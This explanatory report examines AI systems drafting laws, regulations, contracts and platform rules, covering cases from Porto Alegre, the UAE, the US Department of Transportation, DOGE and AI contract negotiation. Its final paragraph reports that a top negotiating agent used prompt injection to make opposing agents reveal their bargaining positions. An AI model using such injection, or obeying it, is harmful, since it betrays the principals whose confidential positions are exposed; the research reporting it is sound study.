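# Risks of AI systems drafting the rules that govern people and institutions

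## What does it mean for an AI system to draft a rule?

A rule is a general text that binds or steers people, such as a statute, a regulation, a contract term, a platform's content policy or an employer's code of conduct. Drafting is the work of turning a policy aim into such a text, with its definitions, thresholds, exceptions and defaults. Until recently only people did this work, but some now hand part of it to language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes an early case from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023 a city councillor, Ramiro Rosário, typed a 49-word prompt into the chatbot ChatGPT and within seconds had a complete bill with justifications. The 35-member council adopted it before Rosário disclosed that ChatGPT had written it.

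Writing the words is only one stage of making a rule, so how much of that law a machine made depends on which stages one counts.

### From noticing a problem to interpreting the text

A rule begins when someone notices a problem and someone chooses a policy to address it. A drafter writes the text, and usually a second document that justifies it. Others review the draft, an authorized body adopts it, and officials, courts and ordinary people then have to interpret it. US law fixes part of this order for federal agencies. An agency must publish a proposed rule, take and consider public comments, and then publish a final rule, as Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* explains. It must follow the same steps to revoke a rule. Lawyers call the process "rulemaking" and the steps of publishing a proposal and taking comments "notice and comment".

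Officials can use a language model at nearly every stage. When they are looking for problems, it can go through more complaints, parliamentary debates and existing policies than any team could read. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) lists this among the main benefits. When they are choosing a policy, it can set out competing views or argue against the option they favour. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) compares a model in this role to a law clerk or research assistant, whose work a manager still has to check.

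Fourie and colleagues think that writing the text is probably what current models do best in policy work. The same holds inside companies, where software will often run the rule. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with formal rules, gives the example of the expenses policy "claims above 500 francs need a receipt". A model turns that sentence into a formal rule in seconds. Most of the work is in checking the draft, which has to parse, stick to a permitted vocabulary and give the expected answers on test cases. The people in charge also need to see which decisions it would change. A person adopts the rule only after these checks.

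Justifying a rule is an important part of drafting it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US rulemaking, requires agencies to give cogent written reasons, as a post on the Yale blog Notice & Comment points out. Writing these reasons takes time and is tempting to automate. At a demonstration for US Department of Transportation staff, the presenter reportedly called most of what goes into the preambles of the department's rules "word salad" that Google's model Gemini could produce, according to Undark (2026). By contrast, the law professor Bridget Dooling, whom Ascher quotes, values this writing because "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

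At the review stage, a model can sort public comments and pick out the significant ones, although an agency may have trouble confirming that the summary is complete without rereading the comments. People still formally adopt the rule, by a vote or a signature, but there are tools for work related to this stage too. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) reports that FiscalNote's PolicyNote helps to draft bills and forecasts whether they will pass. Models also help to interpret rules once they are in force. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that some US federal judges already use AI to research case law and draft opinions, so the same kind of system could write a rule and later help to decide what it means.

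### Degrees of delegation

The lightest use is editing, where a person has written the rule and asks a model to shorten the sentences or make the terms consistent. This is usually harmless, but changing "must" to "should" turns a duty into advice.

A model can also write from detailed instructions, as it did with the expenses rule. A person had already chosen the 500-franc figure and the receipt requirement, and the model only put them into the form of a rule.

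An AI system decides much more of a rule's content when the instruction gives only a broad aim. Porto Alegre's 49-word prompt could not have settled every detail of the ordinance. Rabanos and Spaić distinguish the intention to make a law, which Rosário had, from an intention behind the particular words, which on their analysis was missing. They argue that the text can still be law, since it may be enough that the relevant community treats it as law. The Department of Transportation's presenter, who had told the audience that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, gave it even less instruction, typing in only the keywords of a topic that someone in the audience had suggested. Gemini returned what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one staff member recalled that the binding text seemed to be missing, according to ProPublica.

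In the most automated case, a system revises the rule continuously as data come in. For example, a platform might let software reset its threshold for blocking accounts every week based on the latest complaints. People approve the procedure once and may never look at later versions of the rule. *Hybrid AI Patterns* insists that a person adopt each draft, and continuous revision removes that safeguard.

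A legal line is hard to draw anywhere along this range. Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned to propose a constitutional amendment in December 2026 that would invalidate laws in which AI had replaced human decision-making, but would still allow its use for research and analysis. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human decision-making, and the law professor Ryan Calo warned that such a ban must specify what it forbids, and to whom. Fourie and colleagues prefer a sliding scale, with fuller disclosure as the model's contribution moves from wording to substance. That seems sensible, but a rule's wording is difficult to separate from its substance.

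### One instruction, two rules

Suppose a transport ministry gives a model the instruction "make delivery robots safe on pavements". The robots are wheeled machines that bring groceries and parcels to people's doors, and pavements are what Americans call sidewalks. Here is one draft that obeys:

> **Draft A.** "Delivery robot" means an electric device that weighs less than 120 pounds empty and carries goods on pavements while a person monitors it remotely. A delivery robot must not exceed 6 miles per hour. The operating company must pay for any injury the robot causes, whether or not the company was careless. The local council decides any matter this Act does not cover.

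And here is another:

> **Draft B.** "Delivery robot" means a device that weighs no more than 550 pounds empty and carries goods under remote or autonomous control. On a pavement it counts as a pedestrian, must give way to all other pedestrians, and must not exceed 12 miles per hour. An injured person may claim against the operating company only by proving that the company was careless. Conduct that this Act does not forbid is lawful, and no local council may restrict it.

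The liability clauses are invented, but the rest stays close to real American law. Draft A uses the weight and speed limits in the Washington State Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2023), which also requires operators to follow local ordinances. Draft B takes its limits, and its treatment of the robot as a pedestrian, from Pennsylvania, as set out in *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, a guide for companies from the state transport department, PennDOT. Draft B's last clause is a stronger version of a West Virginia Legislature provision that bars local authorities from restricting the robots' hours or zones.

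An empty robot at Draft B's limits has about 18 times the kinetic energy of one at Draft A's limits, because it has 4.6 times the mass and twice the speed, and kinetic energy increases with the square of speed. Draft B could still follow the instruction, since either draft could be called "safe". Its supporters could argue that a duty to give way protects people better than a low speed limit does, and that bigger robots make fewer trips. Pennsylvania also requires an operator to stay within 30 feet of the robot for the first 180 days.

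A single definition can determine whether a whole body of law applies. Pennsylvania's definition of "pedestrian" includes delivery robots, so they are not vehicles and their owners don't need to title or register them (PennDOT, 2021).

The ministry's instruction left all of these choices open:

- whether the robot is a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and whether its weight includes the cargo;
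- how fast it may go, and whether a second over the limit is an offence;
- how many robots one remote operator may watch at a time (Washington's statute sets no number);
- who pays for an injury, what the victim has to prove, and how much insurance the company must carry;
- whether "safe" covers only collisions, or also a blind person's way along a cluttered pavement;
- whether towns may set stricter limits;
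- what happens in a case that nobody foresaw.

In a small experiment on that question about a second over the limit, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute, along with the legal limits, and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some programmers treated a long stretch of speeding as one offence, others as many, and some allowed a margin. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under the programs they had written, nearly all said no, and the one exception wanted a secret exemption for herself. A drafter given only an aim has far more choices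 to make than these programmers, who started with a finished rule that included a numerical limit.

Delivery robots in Britain are a case the law did not foresee, and the gap has so far had much the same practical effect as permission. The walking charity Living Streets (2026) told the transport secretary that no UK statute defines the robots, though they already run in Sheffield, Leeds, Cambridge and other places. In *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, the transport minister Hendy (2025) thought that they probably count as mechanically propelled vehicles, but said no court had tested the point. The robot maker Starship Technologies complains that officials keep raising the Highways Act 1835, which bars carriages from pavements. It says its robots are not carriages and calls the matter a grey area. In July 2026, answering a written question about disabled and blind pedestrians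 (UK Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026), the government said it would run a trial first and make no permanent regulations without consultation.

### Who drafts without AI

People have always filled such gaps too, and often they are not the people whose names are on the rule. Legislatures employ lawyers who turn members' ideas into bills. In federal agencies, legal and policy experts usually write the rules (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Law firms start contracts from templates. Legal experts told NPR that lobbyists frequently write bills that legislators adopt with few or no changes.

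Delivery robots are an example of this. Farber (2017) reported that Starship helped bring about Wisconsin's bill, which had limits of 80 pounds and 10 miles per hour, and that the company's lobbyists also worked on the proposals in Virginia and Idaho. Stanford CIS's *Amazon and FedEx Push to Put Delivery Robots on Your Sidewalk* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who described companies that had recognised the moment to shape the law "before everyone starts talking about it". Supply Chain Dive notes that companies do not always get their way. The Washington State Legislature published an earlier version of its bill with a limit of 10 miles per hour, which lawmakers lowered to 6.

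So the fair comparison for a model's draft is a text that an interested party may have written. A suspicious legislator can identify the lobbyist behind a draft and question them about the figure of 10 miles per hour. A model's draft has no such author to question, yet it may still contain the same figure if the model learned from statutes that the lobbyist helped to write.

### How a language model writes

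Fourie and colleagues explain that software splits the prompt into tokens, which are common fragments of words, and converts them into lists of numbers. The model uses these to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which the model predicts missing words across an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. Its developers then adjust it to better follow instructions and match human preferences. Because the software picks each token partly by chance, the same instruction could produce 6 miles per hour on one run and 10 on the next.

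This procedure rewards text that resembles good writing on the subject. Such text is often correct, because much of what people write is correct, but Ascher considers the link between plausibility and accuracy loose. Developers can strengthen it by having the model look up sources before it answers, but a reader still cannot tell from smooth prose whether the source supports the sentence. Polish is at least some sign of care in a human drafter's work, because it takes effort, whereas a model produces it without effort.

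*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The long preamble of a regulation may have a similar effect on the people reviewing it, though the experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so the finding may not carry over fully to professional reviewers.

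### Errors, unchosen values and loss of control

An error is a part of the text that is wrong by a standard its drafters already accept, such as a citation to a nonexistent study, a cross-reference to the wrong section, or "may" where the ministry wanted "must". Someone with the sources and enough time can find it and show that it is wrong.

Values that nobody chose are harder to see. Draft B could be free of errors and still let a quarter-tonne machine travel at 12 miles per hour on the same pavement as a wheelchair user, because nobody in authority had considered another speed. Proofreading won't catch this, since 12 miles per hour is neither true nor false, so somebody has to notice that there is a choice and make it.

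People could lose control over rule-making even if every rule were accurate and popular, because control depends on the process and not on any single text. Calo worries that legislators who rely on a model may never learn to write law. Fourie and colleagues warn that institutions may come to depend on tools whose terms the supplier can change without notice. Institutions may also let a system revise rules faster than anyone reads them. *Superintelligence and Law* expects AI agents to influence law more as people give them more latitude. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese shares the concern that legislators could abdicate their role, but he also told NPR that AI might reduce the mistakes and prejudices of human lawmakers. There is little evidence so far of an actual loss of control. In Porto Alegre, a person typed the prompt, and the council voted for the bill when it could have rejected it.

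## Which governments are using AI to write law, and how much does it write?

The clearest cases of AI-written law are still short texts by single legislators, like the Porto Alegre ordinance. Two governments have announced much larger programmes. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a system to draft and update laws across the country, and the US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Most of the public information about these programmes concerns their targets.

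### Bills by individual legislators

The Porto Alegre ordinance dealt with replacing water meters. In *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call it the first enacted law known to be written by an AI. NPR reports similar experiments by American legislators, including a New York bill on rental agreements and an Arizona bill on political deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people).

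| | Porto Alegre, 2023 | New York, 2023 | Arizona, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legislator** | Ramiro Rosário | Clyde Vanel | Alexander Kolodin |
| **What the model drafted** | A whole ordinance, with its justifications | A bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements | Part of a bill regulating political deepfakes |
| **Degree of delegation** | A broad aim in a 49-word prompt | Research as well as drafting | Help with one part of the text |
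| **Disclosure** | Rosário told the council after the vote | Vanel disclosed it himself | Kolodin disclosed it himself |
| **Outcome** | The council passed it unanimously | Vanel introduced it as a proposal | It became law |

Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, also said in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT for portions of federal legislation.

These cases are public only because the politicians disclosed them, so they are little evidence of how common the practice is. In 2023 a legislator could win some attention by announcing an AI-written bill, and Schneier and Sanders think that was often the purpose. Legislators may now have more reason to keep quiet about using a chatbot. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited an answer from Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. NPR reports that opposition politicians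 attacked him for it.

Schneier and Sanders approve of how Rosário used ChatGPT but think he should have told the council before it voted. The text would have been the same, but the councillors might have read it more carefully if they had known that no person had worked through its details.

### The UAE's Regulatory Intelligence Office

In April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a database that connects federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said the system would track the daily impact of laws and regularly suggest updates (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). A month later, the government said it started the project because regulations had multiplied, some were redundant or overlapped, and legislators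 struggled to keep them up to date (UAE Legislation, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025).

Under the plan, the system monitors legal developments abroad and searches the country's own laws for gaps and contradictions. It then proposes a draft, which specialists review. Officials can simulate the draft's effects before they issue it. Once the law is in force, the system measures the results and reports them to policymakers, who may amend the law or publish guidance. The May 2025 briefing also describes a direct connection to government databases, so that the same system can monitor compliance and enforce the rules immediately.

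The UAE would delegate more to AI than Porto Alegre did. Rosário noticed the problem himself and asked ChatGPT for a solution, whereas the Emirati software would also find the problem. Officials could reject any of its proposals, and people would set the parameters for its drafts, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. But if legislators come to rely on the software for their agenda, problems it misses may get no attention. The arrangement also comes close to continuous revision, although a person would still have to sign each change.

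The government expects the system to speed up legislation by "up to 70 percent" but has not explained how it arrived at the number. It could mean that the state would issue laws at 1.7 times the present rate, so a law that now takes ten months would take about six. It could also mean that the time would fall by 70%, so the same law would take three months. The May 2025 briefing describes a cycle shrinking "from months to weeks", which fits the second reading better.

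Faster drafting alone is unlikely to save that much time. Suppose that research and drafting take four of the ten months. Software that did both instantly would still leave six months for consultation, negotiation and approval, a saving of only 40%. To save 70%, the government would also have to shorten the stages in which people argue and decide. Schneier and Sanders likewise write that drafting is rarely the bottleneck and that reaching agreement takes much longer, even within a small monarchic elite. The Dubai Media Office says the system will speed up evaluation and enactment as well as research and drafting. That makes the target more achievable, but the additional saving would come from shortening the human review that officials present as the safeguard.

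A government white paper followed in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Cabinet's secretariat produced it with the consultancy PwC and Presight, an AI company, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The white paper calls the planned database a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws and how they operate. It would include the free zones with their own legal systems, such as Dubai's financial centre. Users could ask which laws apply to a situation, or how a proposed law would interact with existing ones.

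The white paper also sets out "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", a framework in which AI assists legislators and a person decides at every critical point. Maryam Al Hammadi, the UAE Cabinet's secretary-general, said in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The paper's other principles cover transparency, accessibility, continuous improvement, and secure and ethical use.

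One principle puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", which is sensible but hard to square with a programme whose best-known number is a speed target. Marie Chowdhry, a Dubai lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects businesses to face faster regulatory shifts and closer supervision. A large company can pay someone to follow rules that change every few weeks, but a small shop may find frequent changes harder to live with than an outdated rule that everyone already knows. PwC describes itself as the government's strategic partner on the project and is helping to design the system, so the white paper is not an independent assessment.

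In November 2026, Al Hammadi said the government was still developing the system and hoped to open it the following year to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The 70% figure was still a goal. She also mentioned a forthcoming Cabinet decision on self-driving vehicles, but linked it to trials in the country's Regulations Lab, which tests new technologies, and did not credit the drafting system. The government has been open about the programme but has yet to identify a law that the system produced.

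### The US Department of Transportation's Gemini plan

The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines. In December 2025, more than 100 of its employees, including senior lawyers and division heads, attended the demonstration at which a presenter credited Gemini with 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. ProPublica, which uncovered the plan through department records and interviews with six staff members, reported that Daniel Cohen had invited the employees to see "exciting new AI tools". Global Government Forum's *US transport department ‘to use AI to draft regulations’* (2026) identifies Cohen as the department's assistant general counsel for regulation.

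The 80% to 90% figure could refer to words or to hours of work. If the presenter was counting words, the claim is easy to believe, because the preamble to a federal rule is often far longer than the binding text. But the remaining 10% to 20% could then contain every speed limit, deadline and exemption. Gemini's document at the demonstration suggests this, because its binding text was apparently missing. If the presenter meant hours of work, the claim is much stronger, and one short demonstration could not establish it, because a draft generated in seconds may still take weeks to check.

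The presenter expected staff to check the AI's output. Three attendees said he showed little concern about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce, because employees would catch them. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product".

At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a rule should go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready to send to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important regulations. ProPublica reports that Zerzan thought this feasible because Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 170 working hours in 30 days, which in principle leaves almost the whole month for engineers and lawyers to examine the draft.

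They might not get that month if many drafts arrived at once, and Zerzan wanted a lot of them. "We're flooding the zone," he said, according to the meeting notes. A team that received ten drafts a month would have about two working days for each. The department also had fewer people to read them, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since the start of President Trump's second term.

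"We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," Zerzan said in his best-known remark. "We want good enough." That standard can be reasonable, since complex regulations can take years to write, people may get hurt while a safety rule waits, and a routine correction to a form doesn't need elegant prose. But the notes do not show him limiting it to routine rules, and a pipeline regulation that is only good enough could overlook a possible failure. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking".

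Some officials expect to delegate more than drafting to AI. Justin Ubert, who heads a cybersecurity and operations division at the department's transit agency, predicted at an AI summit in January that humans would eventually shift to overseeing "AI-to-AI interactions". If one system drafted a rule and another reviewed it, humans would no longer do the proofreading that the presenter promised.

There is little evidence of actual drafting. A staff member who had been briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that had not yet been published. It is unclear from this account how much of the text the model wrote and how much of that survived review. Zerzan called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules", but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that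 it was leading any wider effort. One of them called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

Seven months later, the better-documented use was more modest. The department's published AI plans described a system that sorts public comments and detects their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report. The system does not write the regulation, but it can affect which objections its drafters take seriously.

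### DOGE's plan to halve federal regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in 2025, wanted to use AI to remove rules. Its leaked slides described a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would examine about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to eliminate half of the 200,000. According to the Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*, which summarises the Washington Post's report on the slides, lists of rules to repeal would be ready in four weeks, and the whole process would end by 20 January 2026.

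One person spending ten minutes on each of 200,000 regulations would need more than 33,000 hours, so DOGE would have needed about 200 people reading full time to finish in four weeks. DOGE reportedly planned for "only a few hours" of human oversight and predicted that the tool would save 93% of the labour of reviewing public comments. At that pace, officials could hardly know what was on a list they approved.

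The selection test also involves a policy choice. Congress often lets an agency decide whether a rule is needed, so a regulation can be lawful and useful even if no statute requires it. A tool that marks such rules for repeal applies the policy that agencies should do only what Congress has ordered. An elected government may choose that policy, but the software would apply it to thousands of rules whose individual merits nobody had discussed.

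According to the slides, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and was responsible for "100%" of deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Neither number shows that a rule was repealed. A "decision" could be just a mark in a spreadsheet, and 100% means little without the total number of deregulations. The administration replied that it had not approved any single plan, and HUD said its process was "far from final".

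Later reports cover SweetREX, a tool that seems to belong to the same effort. Elizabeth Skerry of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes unrestricted AI use in rulemaking, describes it in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*. Its creator, the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, pitched it to HUD and planned to extend it to other agencies. The tool could pick a regulation to repeal, write the proposal to repeal it, analyse public comments on the proposal, and write the final rule. It could also draft a "direct final rule", which skips the usual proposal stage and takes effect unless someone objects.

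Each agency would choose how much human approval to require between these steps. An agency that required little would let one system write the argument for repeal and then assess the objections to it. SweetREX was still in development in August 2025. Skerry writes that it is still unclear whether DOGE ever used it, and HUD has not commented.

DOGE did use a chatbot for another kind of decision. In 2025 its staff asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities involved diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. The public learned of this through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The case shows that a short instruction can decide a large number of cases. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer, warned that officials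 could as easily tell a model to discard every public comment that mentions race or gender, but he did not say that any agency had done so.

### The Republican Study Committee's "Byrd Bot"

In the US Congress, a group of conservative House Republicans has built a tool for one narrow drafting task, writing provisions that comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule. Most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance, but a budget bill can pass by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule limits what such a bill may contain, including by requiring each provision to affect the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether a provision qualifies. In 2025 Republicans had to cut several favoured policies from a large tax and spending bill because the parliamentarian deemed them ineligible.

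The Republican Study Committee developed the "Byrd Bot" to search documents and generate legislative text meant to comply with the Senate's Byrd rule. In January 2026 the committee used it in preparing a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The committee itself announced the tool, saying its purpose was to "generate compliant legislative text and preempt Democrat challenges", but did not say which passages the tool had written. The proposal was a blueprint for a second reconciliation bill that many Republicans in Congress doubted they could pass.

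Here the tool drafts from fairly detailed instructions, since the politicians supply the policy and the tool looks for wording that qualifies. Human staff do the same work, and legislative lawyers routinely anticipate procedural challenges. But a tool could make it easy to try hundreds of wordings. Some might pass the test by giving a non-budgetary policy a token effect on the budget, and the parliamentarian would then have more such attempts to catch.

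### Sorting comments and trimming old codes

Governments also use AI for more routine work, such as sorting public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, has a generative AI tool that classifies each comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral, SEJ reports. Agencies have automated such work for years. The law professor Cary Coglianese told a panel in July 2026 that before then, contractors photocopied the comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by subject. He thinks software now does this quickly and "rather effectively".

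Agencies can receive so many comments that some automation is hard to avoid. When the Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its internet rules in 2017, it received 7.5 million comments that it traced to a single generator of fake e-mails. The Conference Board sees little legal risk in setting such comments aside. It considers using a model to judge which genuine comments are significant much harder to defend, because the agency may be unable to explain how the model reached its judgement. Counting supporters and opponents can also miss the substance of a comment. An engineer who points out an error in a braking formula contributes more than a thousand people who write that they dislike the rule.

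Ohio has gone further than most governments in applying AI to existing law. In 2020 it began using AI to revise its administrative code. Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor and now a US senator, credits the project with removing 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation and has proposed the same approach for federal law. His figure is stronger evidence than the Emirati and DOGE targets because it is a claimed result from a programme that ran. But it comes from a politician who promoted the project, and it measures only length. It doesn't show whether the project cut duplicated text, which would help everyone who has to read the code, or also cut safety requirements, which could do harm even if they were only a few words long.

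France has trained its own model to help with legislative tasks, according to Schneier and Sanders. A government that controls its model can at least decide when the model changes, which an agency using a commercial chatbot may not be able to do.

### The case for AI drafting

Human drafting is easy to improve on in some respects. Schneier and Sanders recall that a single typo in the 900-page Affordable Care Act, a major US health reform, nearly brought the law down in 2015, before the Supreme Court excused the error. Software could plausibly find such mistakes by comparing every clause of a long bill with every other clause, without writing any law itself. A councillor with no legal staff may also be better off with a chatbot's draft than with one from the company the bill is supposed to regulate.

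Schneier and Sanders think speed is the wrong goal for AI drafting, and that its ability to handle complexity is more important. A model can research and write provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases, where a human team would settle for one general rule. For example, a law on delivery robots could replace a single limit of 6 miles per hour with different limits for narrow and wide pavements, school hours, and streets near a hospital. These limits might suit each street better, and the robots could follow them easily, but pedestrians would find them harder to know.

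The same ability would help anyone who wants to hide a favour in a law. The political scientist Amy McKay uses the term "microlegislation" for small loopholes that readers may not notice until they see the effects. For example, a clause could exempt robots in a narrow weight range from the insurance requirement when only one manufacturer sells a robot in that range. Lobbyists already write such clauses by hand. With AI, they could write far more of them and spread them through a longer text, which would make it harder for legislators to find them all.

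Schneier and Sanders worry more about this concentration of power than about invented facts. They point out that the UAE is a federation of monarchies without direct elections of legislators, so its system would help hereditary rulers carry out the policies they already prefer. They also object to politicians who invoke AI to make a project look objective. They are most interested in the Emirati plan's promise of "interactive platforms" on which residents could comment on legislation. Taiwan, Scotland and Kentucky, among other places, have experimented with AI that helps governments listen to the public. Emirati residents, unlike voters in a democracy, could not remove a government that collected their views and ignored them, so they would have to rely on their rulers to act on the comments.

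## How does AI write contracts, platform policies and workplace rules?

Private organisations write many of the rules people encounter every day, such as the terms of a phone contract, a forum's rules on insults or an employer's policy on sick leave. No legislature votes on these rules, and the people who must follow them usually have no say in the wording. They can refuse a contract, close an account or quit a job, but doing so is often worse for them than putting up with a bad rule. Companies also don't have to submit their rules to public notice and comment, so a model's draft can take effect much sooner than a regulation could.

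### From template to signature

Lawyers rarely write contracts from scratch. Suppose a grocer wants to rent two delivery robots for $400 a month. The robot company's lawyer starts from a template, or types the main points of the deal into a language model, which drafts a complete agreement. Some legal departments keep a "playbook" of the terms they prefer, the fallbacks they will accept and the terms they refuse, and the model can draft from that too. The grocer then returns a redline, a copy that marks each deletion and insertion. The model checks the changes against the playbook, recommends accepting some and proposes new wording for the rest. After a few rounds, a person on each side signs.

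The lawyer's prompt may cover only the price, the number of robots and the length of the rental. But the agreement also has to settle who pays for a broken wheel, whether the rental renews automatically, where the parties can sue and how much they can claim. The model fills these gaps with defaults, and if its instructions are to protect the company, the defaults will favour the company. It might write this:

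> The Company's total liability under this agreement, whatever the cause, shall not exceed the fees that the Customer paid in the three months before the claim.

At $400 a month, the limit is $1,200. If a faulty battery starts a fire that does $60,000 of damage to the shop, the grocer or the grocer's insurer bears the other $58,800. The two businesses may never have discussed this limit. A model with no instruction to favour either side could produce the same clause, because suppliers commonly limit their liability and the model learned from contracts that suppliers wrote.

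Human lawyers also write first drafts in their clients' favour, but their time is expensive, so a company can negotiate only so many contracts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using an automated platform in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. A small supplier that kept its old terms because nobody had time to reopen them may lose that protection. On the other hand, the grocer can now ask a chatbot what the liability clause means and how to request a higher limit, advice for which a lawyer might have charged more than the robots cost in a month.

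The grocer can at least try to bargain, but a shopper who orders a delivery gets pages of terms with an "I agree" button and no way to propose changes.

### How courts treat unclear and unfair terms

When a clause has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the one that is worse for the party that supplied the wording. This rule is called *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". Suppose a delivery robot company uses AI to draft an agreement that makes a grocer liable for damage "during a delivery", and an empty robot scratches a car on its way back to the shop. The delivery could end at the customer's door or include the return trip. A court that applied the rule would decide that it ended at the door, so the grocer would not have to pay. The rule should still apply when software chose the words, because the company put them forward as its own.

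Courts often turn to this rule only after the context and the ordinary meaning of the words have failed to settle the question, and they are less willing to use it when both sides had lawyers and negotiated the text. AI agents that negotiate contracts could make the rule harder to apply, because when two agents repeatedly rewrite the same sentence, neither side is clearly its drafter.

The rule also does nothing about a harsh clause that is clear, like the three-month limit. A company can use a model to find and remove ambiguities in its terms. This makes the terms easier for customers to understand, but some customers will lose the only defence they had.

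Under the doctrine of unconscionability, American courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair clause, or the whole contract, even when its wording is clear. They generally look at how the contract was made, such as whether the weaker party had any real choice or the drafter buried the term in small print, and at whether the term itself is unreasonably one-sided. Most courts require some unfairness in both. Under a 1993 European Union directive, a term that a consumer did not individually negotiate is not binding on the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. British consumer law has a similar test. The grocer has less protection, because the directive covers only consumers and American courts seldom find a contract between businesses unconscionable.

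Either doctrine usually helps only after someone brings a case. A shopper who loses $30 to an unfair cancellation fee is unlikely to sue, and people can still end up paying because of a clause that no court would enforce. AI might make this worse if companies start using it to generate different terms for each customer, because a ruling on one customer's clause would then be of little use to the next.

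### When both sides send an agent

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition to find out what makes an AI negotiator effective. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in three invented scenarios, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The scenarios were the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two scenarios involved several issues, and both sides could gain by trading concessions. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini.

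The researchers used another model, GPT-4.5, to score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm instructions reached deals more often, so they earned more points overall in the tenancy and job scenarios. When agents did reach a deal, however, the warm ones got less out of it and the dominant ones got more. Human negotiators face the same trade-off, but *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) notes that few people can be very warm and very dominant at once, let alone for a whole negotiation. An AI agent can be both, even when its opponent is hostile. A company could therefore have the same agent negotiate with every customer, staying friendly while refusing to give ground.

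The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, text that another model mistakes for a command, to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. When an opponent then offered less than it had revealed, the agent's reply was "how am I supposed to do that?", a question taken from the negotiation author Chris Voss. The agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

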